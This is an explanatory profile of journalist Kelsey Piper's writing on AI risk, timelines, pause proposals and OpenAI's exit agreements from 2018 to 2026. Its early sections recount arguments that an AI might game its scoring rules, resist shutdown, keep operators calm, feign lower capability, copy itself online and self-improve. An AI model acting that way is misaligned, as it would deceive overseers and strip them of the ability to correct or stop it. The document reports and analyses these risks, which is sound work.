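# Kelsey Piper's views on AI risk and timelines, 2018 to 2026

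## The 2018 case for taking AI risk seriously

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who has argued since 2018 that advanced AI could endanger humanity. At Stanford University she founded a student group for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how money and careers can do the most good. She also wrote a Tumblr blog, The Unit of Caring. After graduating in 2016 she led the writing team at Triplebyte, a recruiting platform for technology companies, and in September 2018 she joined the news site Vox, according to the EA Forum profile *Kelsey Piper*. A month later Vox launched Future Perfect, the section she wrote for until 2025. In 2023 she and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra started Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. Since 2025 she has been a staff writer at The Argument, a magazine founded by her former Vox colleague Jerusalem Demsas,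 where *The Team* lists her beat as AI, tech, science and politics. The Nation (2025), reporting on the magazine's launch that August, described her Vox columns as "tech-boosting", although she had warned there about the dangers of AI.

In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk about the Future Perfect section's first year, Piper described the section as journalism through an effective-altruist lens, though not as an arm of the movement. The Rockefeller Foundation funded that first year. Piper thought the section would probably turn down money directly from the Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, because readers might then doubt that its writers were free to say what they thought.

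On 2 November 2018, Piper wrote in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018) that AI risk was more than a strange worry of Musk's. On 21 December, Vox published *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (Piper, 2018), a long explainer that set out her case in full through nine questions and answers. The same day, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) announced that Piper had quoted two of its people, Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell.

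### From bad scoring rules to catastrophe

Piper began by distinguishing narrow AI, which outperforms people in one defined field such as chess, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people across most kinds of mental work. AGI did not exist in 2018, but she discussed it because narrow AI was "getting less narrow". Researchers had once written edge detectors by hand for computer vision and borrowed from linguistics for language, but they now used the same learning methods for both, and for platform games. Many old algorithms had also begun to work once researchers could afford to run them with more computing power, and the price of that power was falling by an estimated factor of ten every decade. She granted that no one knew how to build a system that could find its way through an unfamiliar building, or read a book and retain its concepts, a limit that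 was soon overcome.

In her account, the danger begins with an ordinary fault, which is that people tell a system to do one thing when they want another. Campbell argued that the problems of existing systems were small versions of the larger danger. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Piper took examples from a list compiled by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, of "specification gaming", in which a program follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. In one case, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and measured jumping by how far the creatures' feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. A tall pole that flips can raise its feet much higher than a squat creature can jump, so it scores better without doing anything a person would call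 a jump. The software had not malfunctioned, and nothing in it resembled a wish to cheat. It kept whatever scored highest on the researchers' measure.

Other cases were harder to foresee. A program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* found a bug that made a key reappear, and collected points for it again. In another game, the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, and the researchers could not explain why. These cases are good evidence that designers misstate goals and that capable search finds the misstatements. They are weaker evidence of danger, because the damage stayed inside a game and somebody noticed it.

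Piper relied on a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to explain how AI failures could go from comic to lethal. "The Basic AI Drives" argues that almost any AI system will try to gain resources, become more efficient and resist attempts to switch it off or modify it. Piper illustrated this with a chess program, which takes an opponent's piece because that makes a win more likely. If the program can see how to improve how it evaluates positions, use more computers or prevent someone from turning it off mid-game, those steps also make a win more likely. The same kinds of steps would help a system pursue any other goal. This reasoning leads to the scenario that Piper said kept experts up at night, in which a system with the dull task of estimating a number releases a biological weapon on humanity to free the world's computers for the calculation.

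The argument applies to a system that models the wider world, including itself and its off switch, and chooses actions by their predicted effect on a goal. It does not apply to an ordinary chess program, which considers only chess moves. Piper's claim that AI systems "already do that", in the form of glitches in games, went further than her examples, which show programs exploiting a score but not guarding themselves against shutdown. Some people inside effective altruism had similar reservations about the standard arguments. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, argued for "measured skepticism" at an effective altruism conference in London. In a later interview, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he supported expanding AI safety research but complained that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny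 given the money and careers people had staked on them.

Drawing on Omohundro's argument, Piper explained why people might not be able to simply switch off a troublesome machine. A system that could predict that nervous operators would shut it down would have reason to keep them calm, give whatever answers looked safest, or appear less capable than it was. If it had an internet connection, it could also copy itself elsewhere, and unplugging one computer would not stop it. Piper expected companies to connect such systems to the internet because the training data and the money are there.

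Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, is a reason to worry about AI even while it is far behind humans. Piper asked readers to imagine an AI worse than people at everything except AI engineering. It builds a better engineer, which builds a better one still, until a system that began behind humans is well ahead of them. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Whether it would be an explosion depends on how much further improvement each round makes possible, which the explainer leaves open. If each round makes possible a next round half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first step, but if the next round is always at least as large, improvement can continue until it reaches physical limits. This was a thought experiment in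 2018, but by 2026 AI companies were planning to automate their own research.

The last step in the argument is political. Startups, large companies, nonprofits and governments would all be building these systems, and although some would be careful, Piper wrote that "we're at the mercy of the least cautious actor". For example, if ten developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of taking adequate precautions, the chance that all ten did so would be about 60 per cent. A technical solution would therefore not be enough, because every developer would also need a motive to use it and the skill to use it properly. Piper added that nobody had a technical solution in 2018.

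### What Piper asked for

Piper's request in the explainer was modest for an article with "threat to humanity" in its title. She gave no date for AGI and no probability of catastrophe. She reported "intense disagreement" about timelines and substantial disagreement about how likely things were to go badly, and how badly. She noted that there was almost no policy planning or international cooperation, but she pressed for research, to begin before anyone needed the results. She concluded that whether or not humanity ought to be afraid, "we should definitely be doing our homework."

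Accepting that conclusion requires much less than accepting the full chain of argument. Someone who thinks Omohundro is half right and an intelligence explosion is improbable can still agree that a few more people should look into AI risk. Piper estimated that about 50 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety. She compared the field to a climate science in which nearly everyone managed present droughts and fires while some 50 researchers worked on a plan to turn things around.

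Piper's boldest claim was that most experts in AI think it poses a much larger risk of total human extinction than climate change does. Her reason was that people who study existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, think climate change is unlikely to kill everyone. They may well be right, but that is a small group of specialists' judgement about the climate, not evidence of what most AI researchers believe about AI.

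Vox later softened the opening. In December 2018, it said prominent researchers believed that carelessly deployed AI systems "could end all life on earth". A later version changed this to "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future", which is closer to the meaning of existential risk because it doesn't require all life to die. The introduction also originally said the article would explain how AI might pose a "catastrophic threat", but this had become "catastrophic danger" by May 2019, when ArtsJournal's *Should You Be Afraid Of AI?* (2019) quoted it.

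Piper disclosed in the explainer, in brackets, that she had donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017 and 2018, so readers could allow for her sympathies. MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, was the oldest organisation working on technical AI safety. Piper presents its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as one of the main proponents of the view that AI will by default be indifferent to human values.

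Piper also had doubts about popularising the subject. In the 2019 talk she described a simple story, in which technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them before they do. She thought people might need to grasp a more complicated one, in which any developer, public or private, would run into very hard technical problems that even conservative-looking regulation might not solve. She worried that press coverage would spread the simple story and use up public goodwill on it. Effective altruists did find the explainer useful, and the EA Handbook (2020), an introductory course of readings, included it in the chapter on AI.

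### The sceptics, and one who changed sides

The explainer includes some dissenting views. Sceptics of fast progress argued that AI programs still needed enormous pools of structured data and carefully chosen settings, and that self-driving cars were still mediocre after billions of dollars had been spent on them. Others in the field feared that hype would lead to a collapse in funding, as it had before. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had written an op-ed saying that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, and Russell and Allan Dafoe of Oxford replied with one saying that some do. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said people should not fear AI, but wrote that even a very unlikely and distant uprising called for thought and "precautionary measures".

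Piper used LeCun's remark to suggest that the two camps "might not disagree as profoundly as you would think". She was right on the narrow point of whether anyone should study the problem. But she reported what LeCun conceded and hardly explained why he thought the danger was remote, and she gave little more than the headline of Etzioni's case.

Vox itself had published a fuller objection three years earlier. Dylan Matthews, who later helped start Future Perfect and worked there with Piper, attended an effective altruism conference on Google's campus in the summer of 2015. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he complained that a movement that began with global poverty was turning to computer science research "to forestall an artificial intelligence–provoked apocalypse". He suspected that, out of self-interest, computer science majors had persuaded one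 another that computer science was the best way to save the world. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

That remark rested on a calculation by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had estimated that 10⁵² people might one day live if humanity spread between the stars and learned to run human minds on computers. With a number that large, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction has a far greater expected value than any other good deed. Matthews responded with the example of a wizard who asks for ten dollars to cast a spell that will save humanity. If the chance that the wizard is honest is one in 10²⁰, the expected gain is still 10³² lives, so by the same reasoning, one should pay. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Matthews also did not believe that anyone could tell whether a thousand-dollar donation to MIRI would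 cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, saving an expected 10³⁵ lives, or by 10⁻⁶⁵, saving effectively none. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprinted the passage with approval six years later.

Effective altruists answered within weeks. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle and that MIRI did not rest its case on it. Carey added that uncertainty about whether safety research will work is no reason to put its chance of success at one in 10¹⁵, and compared the research to election campaigns, which people join with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of swinging the result. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) also rejected the idea that AI risk was improbable and worth worrying about only because the stakes were so large.

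Alexander (2015), in *Figure/Ground Illusions*, disputed that AI had taken over the movement. Of 813 effective altruists surveyed, 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation, and only one of about thirty conference events was explicitly about AI. But Alexander had not attended the conference, and Matthews was describing what people talked about there. A single year's survey also can't show how the movement was changing.

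Piper argued in her explainer that researchers are building something they do not understand and that few of them are studying what could go wrong. She never mentioned 10⁵² future people, so her case avoids the objection to arguments that rest on such numbers. She acknowledged that the question of priorities remains, since people who think the worry is premature see AI safety as competing for money with causes that sound "a bit less sci-fi".

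Matthews (2026) withdrew the objection that April in *The AI people have been right a lot*, writing that it was by then "extremely obvious that I was wrong". He blamed his mistake on assuming that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting to it, and on dismissing anything that sounded like futurism. People he had met at the conference, including Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had gone on to do work he now thought enormously valuable. Matthews had an interest of his own by this time, having left journalism for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds AI safety work. He still thinks long-range speculation is hazardous and does not expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert soon. He faults himself for dismissing the possibility that AI would matter hugely, not for failing to share any particular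 estimate of its dangers. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj replied that the movement's foresight may have made matters worse.

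## How fast AI is advancing: Piper's view from GPT-3 to 2026

The 2018 explainer gave no date for AGI, and any years or probabilities in the later articles and posts described below are other people's estimates, not Piper's. She did say, with growing conviction, that AI was improving fast and would keep doing so. Nearly all her evidence came from large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue or answer whatever a person types.

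### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and Piper wrote about it for Vox that year. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. *OpenAI's GPT-3*, an item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, highlighted what the extra size made possible. Developers had usually needed to retrain a language model on examples of each new task, but with GPT-3 they could put a few examples in the prompt instead. For example, if the prompt gave three English words with their French translations and a fourth without, the model would often translate the fourth correctly, with no change to its parameters.

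Many people had expected a jump of that size to bring diminishing returns. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, says its writer was as surprised as most when it did not, and takes the result as a sign that neural networks would keep gaining abilities as they absorbed more data and computing power. The hundredfold increase showed that the gains had not stopped yet, which was the point in dispute, though a single increase can't show where they stop.

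Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Piper in 2019 that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced the best results on many hard problems, and that such systems were "scalable". In November 2022 she explained in Vox that he meant a system gets better when its developers spend more money, use more data and train it for longer. GPT-3 could usually do what GPT-2 couldn't, mostly because it was bigger. She wrote that nobody had found the limit of these gains, and that each success drew in more companies and more money to pay for the next model.

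Piper's own moment of realisation came when she told GPT-3 to answer as an extremely intelligent and thoughtful person would, and its answers immediately improved. The change was striking, but it is better evidence about how the model worked than about how fast AI was advancing. GPT-3 had learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and it didn't imitate the most intelligent ones by default.

The November article marks the clearest change in her sense of timing. She wrote at the end that AI safety had long suffered from being about a far-off problem, but that now "the challenge is here". The EA Forum post *New AI risk intro from Vox* singled out this passage for praise, and also pointed out that she had overstated what was already happening. Piper had written that college professors were tearing their hair out over AI-written essays, but the source she linked only described how chatbots could,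 in theory, do students' homework. The only probability in the article came from a survey question about harm, which specified no date. Of the machine learning researchers surveyed, 48 per cent put at least a 10 per cent chance on AI's effects being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and a quarter put that chance at zero.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and more than a million people signed up within about a week. In *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI’s astounding progress* (2022), Piper recommended it as an inventive and "totally untrustworthy" conversation partner. It made things up, and it sometimes refused to say whether men are typically taller than women. She thought ChatGPT was important because it let more people see AI's progress. GPT-3's website had been full of confusing settings, and the public chatbots of the time, such as Meta's Blenderbot,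 were "really, really dumb". People who had been sceptical about AI now told her that this was big.

In that article, Piper made only a short-range forecast of her own. She expected OpenAI's next major model within "weeks or months" and thought that more research would remove many of ChatGPT's flaws, "quite possibly very soon". The model, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, about three months after the article. Piper also reported, without adopting it, a longer forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written on Twitter that "real AGI" could come in the next decade. She concluded that the hype and the fear had at least a little substance behind them, "and maybe a lot".

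### GPT-4 and Planned Obsolescence

A week after GPT-4's release, Piper was the guest on *Freaked Out?*, an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. The introduction cited exam results that had startled people. GPT-4 passed the bar exam for American lawyers at about the 90th percentile, up from about the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and scored at the 88th percentile on the law school admission test, up from the 40th. Exam scores overstate a language model's practical ability, because its training text contains many similar questions and legal work differs from taking the bar exam, but both models had that advantage, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them. Piper and Klein spent much of the conversation on how to respond to the pace of progress, including whether to slow it down.

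Piper and Cotra started the blog Planned Obsolescence partly to publish their thinking about AI. They wrote on the EA Forum that many of their ideas about its technical and policy problems were unwritten or embedded in long technical reports. They wanted to reach people beyond the forums where effective altruists and AI safety researchers talked to one another. The blog opened with seven posts, each with a recording in a synthetic copy of its author's voice.

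Some of the blog's posts made much bolder claims about speed than anything in Piper's Vox articles. According to Cotra and Piper's episode notes in *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, one post argued that a company whose AI could fully replace its staff would be able to multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and that if those AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. This claim concerns how quickly things would move after AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, so a reader could accept it while thinking that point is fifty years away. The notes also don't credit the post to Piper in particular, so the claim isn't evidence of her own timelines.

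Her part is clearer in *Scale, schlep, and systems*, a Planned Obsolescence post that she co-drafted. Cotra published it under her own name on 10 October 2023, according to Ghost's *Planned Obsolescence* listing. The post divides progress in language models into two sources. One is scale, which means training larger models on more data with more computation. Scale increases as companies spend more on chips, each dollar buys more calculations, and researchers get more out of each calculation. Because these three gains multiply, doubling each of them gives eight times the effective computation. Cotra and Piper judged scale to be by far the biggest factor in progress up to that point, and expected large gains from at least another hundredfold increase.

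"Schlep" is their word for the dull work that turns a model into something useful, such as better prompts, extra training on chosen examples, fact-checking steps, web search, and a decent interface. Their example was ChatGPT, which ran on much the same technology as InstructGPT. InstructGPT had been available for months to anyone with an account, but few people outside research used it. ChatGPT differed mostly in presentation, and it reached 100 million users in about two months.

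They also described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model produces its answer one word after another and cannot go back, so writing out the steps lets it work through the problem before committing to an answer. The technique works only on fairly large models and helps the largest most, so scale and schlep reinforce each other. Building on this, they imagined a model with a separate stream for its thoughts, or one that spent days on a single question while writing notes to itself.

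That was a good guess. OpenAI and its competitors soon began training models to reason at length before answering, and much of the progress of the following years came from this. The post also predicted that language models would probably bring major economic change over the next decade, even if nobody trained a larger model than GPT-4. This is the closest thing to a dated forecast about the pace of AI that Piper wrote or co-wrote, and it covers economic effects rather than AGI. The post was frank about the limits of the agents of the day, noting that Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompted itself to pursue a goal, kept doing more research instead of the task.

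### 2025: harder to see

By the end of 2024, some observers were saying that AI progress had stalled. Piper (2025), in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, argued that the standard tests had become too easy to show progress. Models were reaching or passing human scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a much better model can score only slightly higher, so scores level off even if the technology keeps improving. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had done remarkably well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Piper also argued that falling costs and better interfaces would make AI matter more even if scaling stopped producing better models.

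Her explanation of the flat charts is sound, but if the improvements now come in specialist fields that most people can't judge, most people have to take somebody's word for them. Readers who already distrusted AI companies had little reason to be persuaded that this progress was real.

In an interview recorded on 13 February 2025, Piper discussed what the episode's chapter list calls the "reckless pace" of AI development with Just Asking Questions, a podcast from the libertarian magazine Reason. They also discussed superintelligence and whether AI would cause mass unemployment. When the episode came out, Reason warned listeners that some of its remarks about what current models could do were already out of date.

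In May 2025 Piper wrote about *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published it with several co-authors in April. Her article, Vox's *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025), began by asking readers to imagine that the past few years' progress would continue for a few more. In that time AI had gone from writing a few reasonable sentences to writing full think-tank reports of reasonable quality, and from writing no code at all to writing mediocre code on small projects. In the scenario, which she then retold, a company builds a model later in 2025 that specialises in improving other models. The model helps the company pull ahead of its competitors, and in 2026 the company releases AIs that work more or less as employees. Those dates were the forecasters'.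 Piper supplied the premise of continued progress, and asking readers to imagine it is a much weaker claim than saying she expected it.

### Is the progress real?

By then the louder argument in the American press was over whether AI was making any progress worth forecasting. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, bases his skepticism on the AI companies' finances. He argues that they spend far more on chips and data centres than their customers will ever pay, that their products are too unreliable to close the gap, and that the industry is a bubble that a credulous press has helped to inflate.

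In The Atlantic in June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". He argued that they write by making "statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to come next, and that they mimic thought and feeling without having either. He also complained that people who don't grasp how chatbots work will believe they have minds. If he is right, chatbots are only getting better at mimicry, and we can learn little from their improvement about machines that could do what people do.

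The Argument published two replies. The earlier one, Piper's *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (10 December 2025), started from a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart of three possible futures for American income per head. In one, AI makes people about ten times richer by 2034, which would take growth of about 29 per cent a year. In another, humanity dies out and income falls to zero. In the third, the economy roughly follows its present trend. Piper called this kind of forecast "almost comically unhelpful", but more honest than most of what she had been reading.

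Piper reviewed other people's predictions for 2025 and thought that those based on mood had done badly. People who hated AI assumed that it must be incompetent or useless. "I don't blame anyone for hating AI", she wrote, but she thought hating it made them bad at predicting it. She was nearly as critical of people who like technology and therefore expect AI to enrich everyone smoothly, as they think the internet did. She wanted people to treat whether AI is good, whether it works and whether it will matter to the economy as separate questions.

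It does help with Zitron. A company can lose a fortune on a technology that works, as railway investors did in the nineteenth century, so we can't judge from the accounts whether the models are improving. Improvement doesn't prove that revenue will ever cover costs, either. Zitron could be right about the finances of several AI companies and still be wrong about what their products can do. His claims about the products already look weak. Early in 2026 AI Futures, which published *AI 2027*, reported that coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Programmers were choosing to use them for work whose results they could check.

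The second reply, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, appeared in The Argument in 2026 and criticized Harper by name. A hostile reader identified the columnist as Piper in the comments. The columnist first pointed out that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet is only the first stage of training. To illustrate that stage, the columnist asked a raw version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880. Instead of answering, it continued the sentence as if it came from a history book, inventing a politician who resigned under fire. Developers then train a model to follow instructions, and later use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve of. The columnist argued that the resulting system interprets a request and looks for a response its makers would like, and that users can even ask it for deliberately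 unlikely text.

The hostile reader replied that every language model is still a next-token predictor and that all this training merely shifts the odds. ChatGPT does still assign a probability to each possible next token and pick one, but training changes what those probabilities track. In the first stage they estimate what a human writer would have put next, and after reinforcement learning they favour whatever has tended to lead to a good answer. Even in the first stage, "it predicts the next word" doesn't specify how much a system must work out to predict well. Solving the case, for example, helps to predict the last line of a detective story, where the detective names the murderer. So Harper's description of the mechanism is roughly true, but his conclusion about its limits doesn't follow from it.

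Piper also overstated her case when she wrote that almost all of AI's intelligent behaviour comes from work done after a model is trained to predict text. Two years earlier, she and Cotra had called scale by far the biggest factor. The reader had good reason to object that a model has most of its knowledge before anyone trains it how to behave. Reinforcement learning had grown a good deal in those two years, but it still needs a capable model to start from.

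The column also argues from Piper's experience with Anthropic's model Claude. While she was writing the column, Claude found a copy of GPT-2 and installed it on her laptop within five minutes. In another tab, Claude was rewriting parts of a video game, *Pathfinder: Wrath of the Righteous*. Piper and Claude had added three dozen minor characters when the game crashed. Claude found the screenshot of the error, diagnosed the problem and fixed it. Piper concluded that for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict Claude's behaviour is to expect what a very smart, very motivated human would do.

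Readers disagreed, citing their own experience. One had asked Claude to add a major feature to a program and spent so long hunting subtle bugs that the exercise broke even at best. If AI increased productivity so much, this reader asked, "where is the flood of software?" Another called Claude Code, the version for programmers, shockingly good, but would not trust it to operate unfamiliar software without a lot of help, and noticed that Anthropic was advertising over a hundred engineering jobs. The vacancies prove little, because a company whose engineers have become more productive may well want more of them. The question about software is a stronger objection. A game modification is an easy test, since its author can play it to see whether it works and nobody else depends on it. Gains in what AI can do may take years to affect what firms produce. Still, none of this shows that progress had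 stalled. A contributor to Planned Obsolescence who works at METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Within weeks, the contributor said that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### The swing in timelines

Forecasters who do give dates changed them considerably in these two years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, hoped it would make their "3-5 year timeline" feel plausible. That timeline already pointed to 2028 or later, and Kokotajlo soon said that his best guess had slipped to 2028. Early in 2026 the dates moved earlier. AI Futures had been estimating how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI must complete 80 per cent of the time before it could take over coding. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his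 central estimate from three years' work to one. If the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, AI would reach the lower threshold about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months, sooner.

Piper's view changed much less than those of some of the best-known forecasters, who lengthened their timelines and then shortened them during 2025. She said early that year that AI was not slowing down, and she said it again in December. She was right about the direction, but she gave no date of her own, so she had much less to get wrong. When she wrote about automated AI research in September 2026, she cited the companies' dates.

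## Whether AI companies can be trusted and what governments should do

In 2018 Piper asked only for more research into AI risk, but by the spring of 2023 she wanted AI companies to slow down. In *Is it time for a pause?*, published on Planned Obsolescence under her name alone, Piper (2023) wrote that if it were up to her, AI development would slow down at once, and later slow down even more. An open letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had just called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Piper shared the letter's aim but doubted its method.

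### The case for a pause, and the doubts

Many of the people building powerful AI expected a world-changing system within three to five years. Piper thought they were "reasonably likely to be wrong", but she suspected they would be entirely right if given fifteen or twenty years. Her own rough timeline explains why she cared so much about delay. She was far more optimistic about humanity's chances with twenty years to prepare than with five.

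She also thought that alignment researchers could now make better use of the time. After decades of speculation, they had models capable enough to experiment on. They could test a model's abilities, try to change its behaviour and look for signs of deception. On this view, a year's delay in 2023 was worth more than one in 2013, when there was little to study.

Piper cared most about a later pause, at the point when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". She thought developers should ideally make their models slightly bigger, test them, stop to think, and repeat. She acknowledged that it is hard to know when that point is near, and thought a pause in 2023 would be valuable mainly if it helped people learn to recognise it and stop there.

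She thought the letter's proposed six-month pause would achieve little by itself, and that if companies went straight back to work afterwards, people might conclude it had been for show. She was more enthusiastic about requiring outside auditors to check each new generation of models for dangerous abilities, because a pause is hard to enforce. The pause would also affect companies unevenly. OpenAI was perhaps the only laboratory able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so its rivals could use the time to catch up. OpenAI might then feel pressure to train an even larger model than it had planned.

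Readers of the EA Forum's copy of the Planned Obsolescence post raised another objection, taken from Twitter threads by Matthew Barnett. A ban on large training runs doesn't stop chips from getting cheaper or algorithms from improving. If the computing power that a company can afford for training quadruples every year, it doubles during a six-month ban, which is tolerable, but grows a thousandfold during a five-year ban, and somebody could use all of it at once when the ban ended. Barnett thought the ban might well end suddenly, for example if a war broke out and the United States wanted powerful AI to win it. This objection is weak against the letter but much stronger against the long pause that Piper wanted eventually. Her stepwise plan would avoid the jump if governments could keep raising the limit gradually for many years.

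In another post that spring, *The costs of caution*, Piper discussed the complaint that people with terminal illnesses, whom AI might help, cannot wait for a moratorium to end. She thought the complaint was important but still favoured going more slowly.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Audits and public standards work better when the people who know a company best can talk about it freely, and in May 2024 Piper found that OpenAI's former employees could not. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike had resigned just after the company gave ChatGPT a lifelike voice. Leike's announcement read, in full, "I resigned." The two had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people.

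On 17 May, Piper (2024) explained in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* why so few former OpenAI employees would say anything about the company. She had seen an exit agreement that forbade them from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned, which for many was likely worth millions of dollars.

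Two sets of documents together created the threat. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company, and under that company's incorporation documents, vested units would vanish if a former employee did not sign a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened, so a new recruit would have had little reason to worry about it. Employees saw the terms of the release only on leaving, and OpenAI's version included the lifelong ban on criticism. An employee who refused the ban therefore had to refuse the release and risk losing the equity.

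The agreement also offered employees their vested equity in return for signing, though OpenAI already owed it to them. A commenter on the EA Forum's *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* argued that this made the agreement "completely unenforceable", since contract law generally requires something new in exchange for new terms. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law. Even if the agreement was unenforceable, an employee could still stay silent rather than risk millions of dollars to find out.

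Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, took that risk and refused to sign. He left because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", according to an interview quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. He said publicly that he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum of money.

After Piper's article came out, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy, and when she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company had never clawed back any vested equity. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, but said the provision should never have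 been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

In a follow-up in Vox on 22 May, Piper checked that apology against hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The incorporation documents contained the 60-day clause and let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Altman had signed them three times on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release in order to keep the equity. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019.

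Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They show that he approved the powers behind the threat, and a chief executive is responsible for what he signs. But his signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, or that he knew how managers were using those powers on people who left. Piper was more careful, writing that the documents "complicate" the executives' claim and that it was hard to understand how they could have signed without realising. Mowshowitz (2024) made the more damaging point in *OpenAI Fallout* that although OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February, documents Piper published contained the same kind of terms as late as 29 April.

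Piper's reporting did not contradict Altman's other claim, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. But her documents showed how the company could get much the same result without doing so. Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. When one former employee refused the first agreement and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers unless he signed. He would keep his equity but might never be able to sell it.

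In two of the cases Vox reviewed, OpenAI's offer expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time. One representative told an employee that they were "just doing things by the book". An employment lawyer Piper consulted called threats to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Someone who drafts such contracts for a living defended much of OpenAI's conduct to Mowshowitz as standard practice, but thought the one-week deadline was indefensible.

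OpenAI soon told Piper that it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. On 23 May it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not. It was less clear how many people this freed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was "a majority" of past employees. A reader of *OpenAI Fallout* suspected that the company had left out prominent safety researchers, who would be unable to say so if they were still bound. Another replied that a handful of former employees had confirmed receiving the message. This shows that the promise wasn't empty, but not whether everyone got the message. The exception for mutual agreements could alone explain Bloomberg's wording, and it would apply to people senior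 enough to have negotiated their own terms.

Piper called the release "a huge step forward" from Altman's first apology, though she thought OpenAI still had much more to do. She wanted the company to promise that nobody would lose the chance to sell equity for refusing to sign a document or for criticising it. A spokesperson had told her that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this left unclear whether what they had signed made a difference.

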